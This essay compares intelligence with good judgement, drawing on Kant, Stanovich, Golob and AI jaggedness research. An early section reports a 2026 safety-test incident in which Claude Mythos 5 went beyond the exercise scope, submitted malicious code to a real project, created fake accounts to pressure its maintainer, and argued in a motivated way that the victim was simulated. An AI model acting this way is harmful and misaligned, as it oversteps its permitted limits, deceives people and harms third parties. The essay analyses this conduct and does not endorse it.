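| The machine understands what its makers wanted. | Nobody, though Pinker takes the story to deny it |
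| This understanding doesn't change its goal. | Loosemore; Müller and Cannon; Häggström only if the three claims about ethics hold |

Only the claim that understanding leaves the goal unchanged is about what intelligence involves. Pinker's doubts about testing and about single goals could be correct even if the orthogonality thesis is true.

### What current models do

No one has a superintelligence to test, but today's models offer some evidence on whether understanding leads to the right action. They usually grasp what people mean. For example, a chatbot will understand "kill the light" as a request to turn it off. This is strong evidence against the idea that an intelligent machine would take instructions too literally. But an incident in July 2026 suggests that it doesn't settle whether a system that understands what people mean will also act correctly.

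The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well models can hack by having them try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Across 122 runs with several models, AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

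UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintains the project into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the attempt caused no real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

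AISI's researchers then replayed the episode in a simulation with no internet access (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. They let Mythos 5 continue the task, and separately asked it about the situation. After about four additions, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in only three of 25.

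Information about the victim made no visible difference, whereas a direct order usually worked. A system that knows about the harm and doesn't care would behave in roughly this way. But Mythos 5 often stated that the maintainer was simulated, and its reasons were poor. One of the most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. It sometimes took the date, 2026, as evidence that the whole environment was artificial. It also argued that the exercise must have a solution, so the route it had found must be an intended one.

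The clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found all favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. Less capable Anthropic models produced fewer of them, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the pattern. Järviniemi and colleagues call it motivated reasoning. They suspect that training favoured conclusions that help finish a task, whether or not the evidence supports them, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training methods needed to confirm this.

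Neither side of the older debate paid much attention to the possibility that pursuing a goal could distort a system's beliefs. The reply that the machine knows but doesn't care depends on the machine having accurate beliefs and a bad goal, but in Mythos 5 the beliefs themselves seem to have been distorted by pursuing the goal. That also counts against Loosemore's expectation that an intelligent system would notice and repair its own contradictions, although Mythos 5 is far from the superintelligence he was discussing.

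Models often attacked without explicitly reasoning about harm to real people; such reasoning appeared in only 11 to 57 percent of the runs with attacks, depending on the model. Müller and Cannon had raised the possibility of an agent that could reflect on its goals but wouldn't, and Häggström considered it an open question how often a superintelligence would reflect on its goals. Current models can evidently fail to reflect even on the harm they are about to do. Their answers to direct questions about harm are weaker evidence of what they considered while attacking, because the questions themselves may have prompted them to consider the harm.

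A wider test with 100 simulated scenarios gives mixed evidence on whether more capable models show more restraint. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 percent of runs, compared with 8 percent for the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 held back, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so they may have been unable to attack more than unwilling. Astra's figure is harder to interpret because in 89 percent of runs it stated that the results it saw were fabricated.

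Anthropic's later models did far better, with a rate of 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and no attempts by Opus 5.5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' greater awareness of being tested. If training caused it, that would be good news about safety, but it wouldn't show that understanding alone corrects a bad goal.

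Whether Mythos 5 was being stupid depends on what it was trying to do. If it was trying to complete the exercise as its users intended, the attacks were systematic stupidity, because it made them repeatedly, they defeated the purpose of the exercise, and it could usually explain what was wrong with them when asked. If it was trying to get the data by any means, it picked a risky plan that failed. Asking the model which goal it had wouldn't help much, since its answers are a poor guide to what it does.

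## Intelligence and good judgement as separate capacities

Like Mythos 5, people often act badly even when they can explain why they shouldn't. Someone can be quick, learned and articulate and still have poor judgement. Philosophers and psychologists have given very different accounts of what such a person lacks.

### Cleverness, learning and stupidity

In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (VI.12), Aristotle says that cleverness, the skill of reaching whatever target one has set, is admirable if the target is noble and mere villainy if it is bad. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and a good target. Aristotle thinks that only people of good character see which targets are good, because vice gives people false beliefs about what is worth pursuing. A successful telephone fraudster is therefore clever but not wise. Aristotle also remarks (VI.8) that young people can become excellent mathematicians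 but don't seem to become practically wise, because wisdom deals with particular situations, which people learn about from experience.

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (A133/B172), Immanuel Kant says that a lack of judgement is what is properly called stupidity, and that no school can cure it. By judgement he means the ability to tell whether a case falls under a rule. Suppose a doctor has memorised the signs of every disease but can't tell which disease her patient has. Her teachers could give her another rule about when to apply the others, but she would then have to judge whether that rule fits this patient. However many rules they add, at some point she has to recognise that one applies without relying on another rule.

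Kant called a lack of judgement stupidity, and thought that learned physicians, judges and statesmen could all suffer from it. The philosopher Sacha Golob explains in *A New Theory of Stupidity* that Kant distinguished it from slowness, so a simpleton who can't grasp much isn't stupid in his sense. Kant argued that applying a rule takes judgement, and that any further rule for applying it would take judgement too. This is a good argument that nobody can teach judgement by rules alone, but it leaves open other ways of teaching it, and Kant himself says that examples sharpen it. Supervised practice on real patients presumably helps young doctors in this way.

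In a 1937 lecture on stupidity, the Austrian novelist Robert Musil distinguished plain dullness from a "higher" stupidity found in intelligent people, which he called a failure of intelligence more than a lack of it. He considered this second kind far more dangerous. Golob also cites a remark from Musil's novel *The Man Without Qualities* that nobody would want to be stupid if stupidity didn't look so much like talent, hope or progress. This may help explain why able people fall for bad ideas, but Musil doesn't explain what goes wrong in their thinking.

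### Stanovich's three-part model

In *Dysrationalia*, Stanovich (1993) proposed the title word as the name of a learning disability, by analogy with dyslexia. It describes people who think and act much less rationally than their intelligence would suggest.

The definition relies on a gap between two abilities, so it matters how broadly psychologists define intelligence. If IQ tests also covered judgement, people who judged badly would score lower, and much of the gap would disappear. Stanovich therefore wants to define intelligence narrowly. In Scientific American, he criticises psychologists who speak of "practical intelligence" or "interpersonal intelligence", because he thinks these terms add to the prestige of IQ without changing what the tests measure. In Big Think's *Why do smart people do dumb things?*, he says that "a smart person being stupid" sounds contradictory only because "stupid"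 can mean either slow to learn or prone to poor decisions.

Many psychologists divide thinking into intuition and reflection, which Evans and Stanovich (2013) call Type 1 and Type 2 processes. Stanovich's model divides reflection again, which gives three parts:

- The autonomous mind produces responses that start by themselves when something triggers them, such as alarm at a loud noise or a well-practised skill.
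- The algorithmic mind can override such a response. To do so, it has to keep an imagined situation separate from the real one while the person works through it, which Stanovich calls decoupling. In Beautiful Minds' *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, he conjectures that tests of abstract reasoning mainly measure how well people can keep this up.
- The reflective mind determines whether the person starts to override at all. It consists of thinking dispositions, such as how much information someone gathers before making up their mind.

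In Progress Focused's *Interview with Keith Stanovich* (2009), Stanovich describes the difference between the algorithmic and reflective minds as the difference between cognitive ability and thinking dispositions. IQ tests measure cognitive ability but mostly miss thinking dispositions.

One of Stanovich's own problems shows where an able person can go wrong. A trial of a new treatment had these results:

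| | Improved | Did not improve |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 200 | 75 |
| Not treated | 50 | 15 |

Among the treated patients, 73 percent improved (200 out of 275), compared with 77 percent of the untreated ones (50 out of 65). These figures are no reason to think that the treatment helped, but most people conclude that it works.

A highly intelligent hospital director reading this table might automatically conclude that the treatment must be good because 200 is a large number. If nothing makes her doubt this, she approves the treatment. Her reflective mind has failed, so she never uses her ability to do the arithmetic.

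If she does stop to check, she has to set aside her first impression and imagine how the same patients would have done without the treatment. If she is exhausted or someone keeps interrupting her, she might work out the 73 percent, lose track of her reasoning, and go back to her first answer. This is a failure of the algorithmic mind, and it's the least likely failure for someone with a high IQ, at least on a problem this easy.

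She could also be alert and able to concentrate, but never have learned to compare treated patients with untreated ones. Stanovich calls the rules, knowledge and strategies that people need to think well "mindware", a term he takes from the psychologist David Perkins. A director with this gap might calculate the 73 percent correctly and regard it as proof. The gap also makes the mistake harder to notice, since someone who has never heard of a control group has no reason to look at the bottom row. In *Overcoming Miserly Processing*, Stanovich lists mindware as a third requirement of rational thought, alongside detecting the need for an override and carrying it out.

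Finally, she might have learned something harmful. If she believes that patients' stories are better evidence than any table, she may see the bottom row, understand it, and dismiss it. Stanovich calls such beliefs contaminated mindware. According to *A Taxonomy of Bias*, they lead to harmful actions and resist criticism, and they are often complicated enough to attract people with high IQs at least as much as anyone else.

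Automatic responses can be correct. A statistician who has analysed hundreds of trials may look at the bottom row first without effort, because practice has made the rule automatic. Stanovich says that the vast majority of automatic responses are rational. Stanovich and West (2004) add in *The rationality debate as a progressive research program* that they never meant to call either type of process rational or irrational, since only the whole person can be judged that way.

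The model plausibly explains why a gifted investor falls for one fraud after another. Stanovich calls an environment hostile if mental shortcuts lead people astray there, or if other people arrange the cues to exploit them. IQ tests are much friendlier, because their questions often contain no tempting wrong answer and their instructions try to make clear what to do. A fraudster makes the wrong answer tempting and the situation unclear, so the investor can be very good at reasoning and still not use that ability when it matters.

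### Whether the division is real

A review of Stanovich's 2011 book *Rationality and the Reflective Mind* objects that he seems to assign a function to the algorithmic mind only because IQ tests measure it. If that were the only basis for the division, the claim that IQ tests miss the reflective mind would be true by definition and would tell us nothing about how people think.

A puzzle by the computer scientist Hector Levesque provides some independent support. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? More than 80 percent of people say they can't tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. But the answer is yes either way: if she is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Most people can work this out if someone tells them to consider both possibilities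 or removes the option "cannot be determined". So they had the ability and didn't use it, and we can see this without an IQ test.

Good judgement can be separate from intelligence without being a single capacity that some people have and others lack. Stanovich denies that there is a general factor of rationality comparable to g. He compares rationality to life stress, which researchers define by adding up events such as a divorce, a lost job and a death in the family. Those events need not occur together, and someone who is good at estimating probabilities may not be good at resisting a sunk cost. He says that one of his greatest regrets is publishing a combined score for rationality, because it suggested that there was a general factor. On this point he is closer than Kant is to people who think that intelligence is many abilities.

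### Working with the wrong concepts

Golob's own theory reverses Kant's. Kant's stupid doctor has the right concepts and can't apply them, whereas the people Golob has in mind don't have the right concepts. He defines a person or group as stupid, with respect to a particular goal and concept, if two conditions hold:

1. Using the concept undermines their pursuit of the goal.
2. They use it because they have no better concept for the purpose, or have only a weak grasp of one.

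Golob's main example is Douglas Haig, who commanded the British forces on the Western Front from December 1915. Sir Ian Hamilton, who led the Gallipoli campaign, supposedly said that Haig, who had trained in cavalry warfare, thought of the trenches as "mobile operations at the halt", meaning a cavalry campaign in which nothing was moving. Golob claims that if Hamilton was right, Haig's conduct was stupid, because his concepts got in the way of the victory he badly wanted. He doesn't claim that Hamilton's description is fair to Haig, whose reputation historians still dispute.

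The remedy depends on the cause. If Haig had understood trench warfare but was too lazy to think about it, the army could have replaced him with someone more energetic. If every British officer had learned the same outdated concepts in training, a new general would have had the same problem, and a more intelligent one would probably have done little better. Golob therefore compares stupidity to a public health problem. Most people get most of their concepts from their society, so he would rather reform the officers' training than blame Haig.

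Golob's definition of stupidity is narrow enough to exclude some foolish behaviour. The mathematician John Allen Paulos lost a lot of money in a series of increasingly bad stock market bets, which Stanovich uses to show that ability doesn't prevent foolishness. Golob agrees that Paulos was foolish but wouldn't call him stupid if the cause was plain stubbornness. The definition is broad in another way, because it counts Aristotle's physics as stupid if he had the same aims as modern physicists, although Golob suggests that we needn't blame him for it.

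Systematic stupidity covers a different set of cases because it requires a repeated failure that the agent had the means to avoid. Stubborn losses can qualify, but Aristotle's physics doesn't, since nobody in his time could have been expected to come up with the modern concepts. If Hamilton was right about Haig, his case is less clear. Golob points out that better ways of thinking about the front were available to Haig, because some of his contemporaries, such as Rohr on the German side, already had them, but it is harder to acquire a rival's concept than to look up a fact.

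### Who decides what is irrational

The psychologist Robert Sternberg objected to dysrationalia almost as soon as Stanovich proposed it. In his 1993 paper, Stanovich had cited a survey of Canadian members of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, in which 44 percent believed in astrology, 51 percent in biorhythms (fixed cycles that supposedly govern people's moods and abilities), and 56 percent in visitors from other planets. Sternberg replied that nobody had conclusively proved any of these beliefs false. In 1994 he accused Stanovich of calling people dysrational for beliefs that Stanovich didn't accept, and warned that the label could easily be misused. He also complained that Stanovich had no theory of what caused dysrationalia and no way to measure it.

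Stanovich answered that people can also misuse the concept of intelligence, which Sternberg had not given up. More importantly, he argued that we should judge whether someone is irrational by how they arrived at a belief, whatever the belief is. The Mensa members would be irrational if they had ignored or misjudged the evidence, even if aliens turned out to have visited.

This is a good answer in principle, and Sternberg's demand for conclusive proof was too strict, since a belief can be unreasonable long before anyone refutes it. But a survey of people's beliefs doesn't show how they formed them. Stanovich and West later ran an experiment that avoids much of this problem. They told one group of Americans that a German car was eight times likelier than a typical family car to kill people in other vehicles, and 78 percent wanted to ban its sale in the United States. They told another group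 the same about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and only 51 percent thought Germany should ban its sale. Some people may have been reluctant to tell another country what to do. Still, the experimenters could see that people were applying different standards without having to decide whether dangerous cars should be banned.

Sternberg's worry was partly justified. In 2016, Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak published a test of rational thinking that included a section on belief in conspiracies, which treated no belief at all as the ideal. Stanovich has since told Beautiful Minds that this approach has numerous defects, because real conspiracies happen regularly and some suspicion is rational. He says the field relied too much on researchers' own intuitions about what counted as bad thinking, which is close to what Sternberg had accused him of. In a 2018 reply to Sternberg, Stanovich also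 doubted that more rationality, intelligence or wisdom would remedy some of society's problems. He thinks many political disputes are conflicts between values, and that it is a mistake to assume the other side would give way if it reasoned better.

### What could apply to a machine

Some of these ideas depend on human psychology. Stanovich thinks that people avoid decoupling because it takes a lot of mental effort, and because evolution made it unpleasant to lose touch with the real world for long. A language model has no such evolutionary history. The price of computing time could push it towards quick answers, but its developers can decide to spend more. IQ tests are a guide to the algorithmic mind only in people, because a model could get the same score in a quite different way.

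Kant's regress applies to any system that works only by explicit rules. It is therefore a problem for the logical machines that Loosemore criticised, but much less of one for neural networks, which learn largely from examples. Kant's claim that bad judgement is incurable applies even less to neural networks, because developers can retrain them.

The difference between being able to check an answer and starting to check it is much easier to apply, since we can test for it without knowing what happens inside the system. Fable 5.2, for example, could fix its literature course but didn't start until Mollick complained. The idea of mindware also applies, because a model trained on vast amounts of human writing will encounter both the logic of control groups and the rules of astrology, and its developers have to get it to rely on the right one.

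Mythos 5 is harder to classify under Golob's theory. It treated a real software project as part of an exercise, which looks like Haig's mistake of applying a concept from a familiar setting where it didn't belong. But its answers to the researchers' questions suggest that it had the right concept. Golob would probably call it biased, the term he uses for a politician who understands the best drug policy but persuades himself that a more popular one works better. If the model was biased, teaching it what a real project is would do little good, and its developers would need to change whatever made it favor the convenient conclusion.

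In Stanovich's model, people can also reflect on their goals by imagining different desires and asking whether they would prefer to have them. He mentions a 2024 paper in which Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen argue that if human-like intelligence requires this ability, a human-like AI could make choices that transform what it values most. Müller and Cannon hoped that such reflection would lead a machine to drop an absurd goal. But it could also lead a machine to drop a good one, unless it somehow also has the good character Aristotle required.

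## Intelligence as many abilities with no single scale

Stanovich denies that rationality has a general factor, but he accepts that cognitive ability has one, at least in people. Other critics doubt that any single scale could rank people and machines together. On their view, a system can be smart and stupid at once because the two aren't opposite ends of one scale, and nobody can answer "Is Claude smarter than a doctor?" without first specifying which ability to compare.

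### The case against a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) criticise what they call the linear model. In this model, AI starts out narrow and less intelligent than humans, reaches human level, and then continues along the same line to superintelligence.

Some argue that "human level" is a poor marker of intelligence. It shifts, because mastering chess counted as a peak of human intellect until machines did it. It is vague, because nobody has settled how far a machine's ability to absorb vast amounts of text should make up for its weaknesses. It is also arguably unprincipled. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling. People can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads or detect electrical fields in water, and we could all fail a test designed around a dolphin's abilities.

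Listing every kind of mental task, weighting each one, and adding up the scores doesn't avoid these problems, because the total depends on the weights. A system might get 3.56 under one set of weights and a very different score under another, equally plausible set. This objection also applies to Legg and Hutter. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but deny that there is a correct way to add up the results. In the earlier toy case, the choice of weights determined which agent scored higher.

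The objection still allows some comparisons. If one system is at least as good as another at every task and better at some, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. And if scores on different tasks rise and fall together, most reasonable weights will give similar rankings. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument therefore depends partly on how weakly the abilities are related, which researchers can measure. The argument is strongest when each side is far better than the other at some tasks, as is the case with people and current AI systems.

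### Savant systems and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who distinguishes superintelligence from what she calls savant systems. A savant system exceeds people in at least one area and falls well short of them in others. Schneider counts chatbots as savant systems. They can do too many things to be narrow AI like a chess program, but to match an ordinary person they would have to get worse at some things and better at others. She warns that if we expect AI to act just like us before it overtakes us, superintelligence could catch us off guard.

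Schneider's term seems to come from savant syndrome, in which someone with a cognitive or developmental disability has an extraordinary skill, such as naming the day of the week for any date in the last century. Many autistic people object to this label because others have often stereotyped them as savants. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's own term, "strange intelligence", openly depends on who is judging. An intelligence is familiar to us if it works like ours, so a dog's is more familiar than an octopus's. An intelligence can also behave in familiar ways even if its inner workings are strange to us. For example, a chatbot might write just like a person but produce its sentences in a completely different way.

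A mind that works differently from ours should make different mistakes. For example, changes to a picture that no person would notice can make an image-recognition program mislabel it. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that these programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, though some critics had concluded that the programs had never learned the concepts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that people lack general intelligence. They conclude that a bizarre failure doesn't, on its own, show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. A high score on an IQ test doesn't show that it has broad abilities, either.

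This is right about what one blunder can prove, but it doesn't excuse the blunder. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives an example in his *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, which an AI system wrote from one of his talks. A coding agent working on his app matched payments to user accounts by email address, although customers may pay with one address and log in with another. AI's ability to prove theorems doesn't help a customer who pays and gets nothing. People also cope with optical illusions partly by learning where they occur and checking with a ruler, whereas users of AI often don't know where it makes this kind of mistake.

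### Where jaggedness comes from

O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traces the word "jagged" to a paper that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues posted in September 2023. In their field experiment, AI improved management consultants' work on some tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. They called the boundary between the two a "jagged technological frontier". In July 2024 Karpathy wrote about "jagged intelligence", pointing out that the best models could solve complex maths problems but gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Mollick replied three minutes later with a link to the paper, and Karpathy wondered whether he had come across the phrase there.

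Karpathy also gave the best-known explanation. He argues in *Verifiability* that AI improves fastest at tasks it can practise, which means the model can start again after each attempt, make many attempts, and get an automatic score for each one. Mathematics and code meet all three conditions. Creative and strategic tasks, and those that need common sense about a particular situation, mostly don't. Models get better at them only by imitating people or by carrying over what they learned elsewhere.

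This fits the proof of the Riemann hypothesis well, since Lean can accept or reject every step. But it can't be the whole explanation, because a computer can also check instantly whether 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. In the 2026 talk, Karpathy added that a model's strengths depend on what its developers chose to train it on, how much data they had, and how much money the skill is worth. He suspects that GPT-4 got better at chess partly because its developers included many more chess games in its training data. The longer list is more plausible but harder to test, because with four factors and no agreed way to measure them, one can explain almost any strength or weakness after the fact.

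The explanation also assumes that practice at one task helps fairly little with others. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, thinks this limited transfer is the deeper problem. The Yale Review quotes him saying that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people".

### Simple questions that models get wrong

One of the best-known chatbot failures on a simple question in 2026 began with a post on the social network Mastodon. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that a user told four chatbots he wanted to wash his car and the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. All four told him to walk, which would have left the car at home.

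The company Opper then put the question to 53 models, and 42 said walk, according to its *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. When the tester asked each model ten more times, only five were right every time, as he reported in *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*. He also had 10,000 people answer, and 71.5 percent said drive. So most models did worse than people, but some people made the same mistake.

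At least one of the models that failed was able to get it right. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes tests on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With only a short template for structuring its reasoning, the model was right in all 100 runs. When the same template was part of the much longer instructions for a commercial product, it was right in none of 20 runs with one version and six of 20 with another.

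*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,145 questions of this kind. In one, somebody wants to carry water in a slotted spoon, and in another, to use a lighter 50 metres under water. Each question includes numbers that can lead a model into calculating. Of the 12 models, the best, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided this trap 54.8 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 45.5 percent, and the weakest 8.8 percent. These figures exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept questions that a model had already got wrong.

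The models often knew the relevant fact when the researchers asked about it separately. On 22 percent of the questions, GPT-5.5 noticed the problem and went ahead with the task anyway. If we judge the models by what the user wanted, this pattern is systematic stupidity.

It is less clear whether the best current models still do this. In chorrocks's May 2026 retest, *The Carwash Test, Part II*, 21 of 51 runs failed. Four versions of GPT, from 5.2 to 5.5, gave the same wrong answer word for word when the tester turned off their step-by-step thinking. None of these tests covered Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Even if both answered the original question correctly, they might have seen it in training, since it is now famous. New questions of the same type would be a better test. Wu and colleagues found that models with stronger general reasoning fell for fewer traps, so the newest ones probably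 do better.

In the more recent *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler let models steer a real Toyota Corolla around a course marked with cones while a person sat ready to brake. GPT-6 Astra got halfway on its first attempt and finished on its second, taking more than five minutes to cover 135 metres, at about a third of walking pace. Claude Fable 5.1 got no further than 45 percent of the way in three attempts. The poor driving looks more like inexperience than stupidity, since nobody had built these general-purpose models to drive.

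### Measuring jaggedness

How jagged a model looks depends on what one compares. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, suggest three kinds of comparison:

- Cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning. Ten or twenty categories are enough, but a model's score on them may not predict how well it does real work, and they could miss skills that people don't have.
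- Practical skills, such as coding and writing. Users find these easier to interpret, but one official European list has about 14,000 of them.
- Deployed impacts, or what people actually use a model for and what that is worth. This is useful to governments, but they can measure it only after the effects have begun.

For any of these, Morris and colleagues propose a jaggedness index. They work out how many standard deviations the model is above or below the human average on each task, and cap the result at three in either direction. The index is the standard deviation of those results. It is zero if the model is ahead of people, or behind them, by the same amount on everything. They illustrate it with a maths competition and a set of visual puzzles:

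| Model | Maths | Visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well on the puzzles as someone in the bottom 16 percent, and its successor scored above average. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to stay ahead at some things as long as AI's architecture differs from ours. They may be right, though this weakness disappeared within one generation of models. Morris and colleagues also expect jaggedness to last, but they say a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself the abilities it lacks.

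Two tasks are far too few to measure how jagged Gemini is overall, and the objection about arbitrary weights also applies to the choice of tasks. The cap causes another problem as models improve, because a model that exceeded it on every task would get a jaggedness score of zero, however uneven its abilities were.

### Why a good average can mislead

Morris and colleagues also distinguish the jaggedness that benchmarks measure from the jaggedness that users experience. The economist Joshua Gans explains how the two can differ in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026). He imagines a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The pylons represent things the model has learned, and the spans represent gaps where its answers are estimates based on what it has learned nearby, so its answers are less reliable on longer spans.

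Half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8, so the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 20 percent of the distance on short spans and 80 percent on long ones, so the average she experiences is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If she can accept an average of at most 6, she would wrongly conclude from the engineer's figure of 5 that the bridge is safe. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. In Gans's full model, where the pylons stand at random points, a randomly chosen question falls in a gap that is on average twice as long as the average gap. The expected error is therefore also twice what one would calculate from the average gap.

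Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 metre and 4 metres. The walker still spends 80 percent of her time on the long spans, so the bridge is as uneven as before. Gans thinks this is why surprising failures persist as benchmark scores improve. But the average span the walker experiences falls to 3.4 metres, well within her limit. So in this model grave errors need not persist, at least if new knowledge fills the gaps evenly. Gans notes that real coverage is patchier, which could leave some regions hard even for very large systems.

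Someone who knows where an AI system is reliable can use it for those tasks and find another way to do the rest. The system can therefore be worth having even if relying on it for everything would be foolish. Learning where it is reliable takes time, especially when there are many kinds of task.

Gans later applies the idea to organisations in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026). An organisation does worse than the benchmark exactly when the tasks it most often gives the system are the ones the system handles worst. Suppose a model gets 2 percent of contract questions and 20 percent of tax questions wrong. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, its error rate is 11 percent. A firm that asks about tax nine times out of ten would have an error rate of 18.2 percent, while one that asks about contracts nine times out of ten would have a rate of 3.8 percent.

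### People and chimpanzees

In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that intelligence isn't a single quantity but argue that this is little comfort. Humans reached the moon despite the many limitations of their intelligence. Animal intelligence can't be reduced to one number either, but people are clearly far ahead of chimpanzees. A superintelligence could likewise have weaknesses and still be far ahead of us.

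This comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks jaggedness makes AI harmless. One side can dominate another without being better at everything, as long as its weaknesses don't matter much in the contest. But it doesn't show where an AI system's weaknesses will be. Morris and colleagues suggest that a very jagged system might be unable to carry out a complicated plan across many fields without people to fill the gaps. They also worry that a system with superhuman skill in one field and little common sense could cause accidents by pursuing a narrow objective without foreseeing the consequences.

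The reply also does not settle whether a dominant system would make grave errors. Humans remained dominant over chimpanzees throughout the First World War, but the war was still a catastrophe for the people who fought in it.

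## Whether more intelligent people reason less badly

People who score higher on cognitive ability make fewer mistakes on most tests of the classic reasoning errors, but the size of their advantage depends a lot on the error and on how researchers measure it.

The usual measure is a correlation, which is 0 when one score does not help predict the other and 1 when it predicts the other perfectly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two scores have in common.

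### Three estimates of the link

Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, put the correlation between cognitive ability and performance on many probabilistic and scientific reasoning tasks at roughly 0.20 to 0.35. Even at 0.35, ability and performance share only about 12 percent of their variation. They conclude that intelligence is "no inoculation against many of the sources of irrational thought".

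Much of this work used university students, whose ability varies less than the general public's, and this makes correlations with ability look smaller. For example, if students' scores vary two thirds as much as everyone's, a correlation of 0.30 among students corresponds to about 0.43 in the whole population. Stanovich and West say that large gaps between intelligence and rationality remain possible even after such corrections.

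They found a much higher correlation with their own later test, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART), which they published with Toplak in 2016. It has 20 subtests on subjects ranging from syllogisms to financial literacy. The total score correlated 0.695 with a short set of ability tests made up of analogies, antonyms and a word checklist.

Ritchie (2017), in *Review of: The Rationality Quotient*, argues that this figure refutes the book in which it appeared, since the book says that IQ tests "ignore" rationality. He overstates the overlap when he writes that the CART shares over two thirds of its variance with the ability tests, apparently because he read the correlation itself as a share of variance. In the same sentence he gives the correct figure of nearly 50 percent (0.695 squared is 0.48).

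Ritchie's argument still works with the right figure, but only against the claim that IQ tests can't predict who is rational. Someone's IQ score is a good guide to their total on the CART. The argument doesn't refute the claim that IQ tests leave out rationality, since they contain no questions about base rates or sunk costs.

He also complains that the CART's creators declined to ask whether it predicts anything important that IQ doesn't. He says that without such evidence, a new test may only measure what an old one already does. For *Rationality, superforecasting, and other psychometrics*, Leech, Yagudin and Grilo (2023) went through the papers that cited the CART and found no further work on its properties as a test.

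The third estimate comes from Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*. They tested 331 people aged 18 to 35 from the Georgia Institute of Technology and the city of Atlanta, about half of whom had been to college. Each person took ten tests of cognitive ability and four of rationality:

- In the conjunction task, people read about someone who sounds like a feminist activist, then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.
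- In the stereotype task, a researcher draws one person at random from a group of, say, 996 women and 4 men. The description sounds like a man, but the person is almost certainly a woman.
- In the card task, which the psychologist Peter Wason invented, four cards show A, D, 4 and 7, and people choose the two they must turn over to test the rule that any card with an A has an even number on the back. Most people pick the A and the 4. The right choice is the A and the 7, since only an A behind the 7 could break the rule.
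- In the diagnosis task, people estimate the chance that a patient with a positive test result is ill, as in Stanovich's virus example.

Burgoyne and colleagues then estimated one factor for what the rationality tests had in common and another for what the ability tests had in common, which filters out much of the random noise in each test. The two factors correlated at 0.54, so they shared 29 percent of their variation. When the researchers fixed the correlation at 1, the model fitted the data significantly worse, which is good evidence that the factors aren't the same.

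Burgoyne and colleagues had to leave out the diagnosis task because people who did better on everything else did worse on it. This may be partly because a vague guess can be closer to the right answer than a common mistake. In one problem the answer is 67 percent, so someone who says 50 because they have no idea gets closer than someone who trusts the test and says 99.5. But they acknowledge that the result could also be evidence against a single rationality ability. The factor for the three remaining tasks accounted for 74 percent of the variation on the conjunction task but only 11 percent on the card task, so it mostly reflects how well people handle probabilities.

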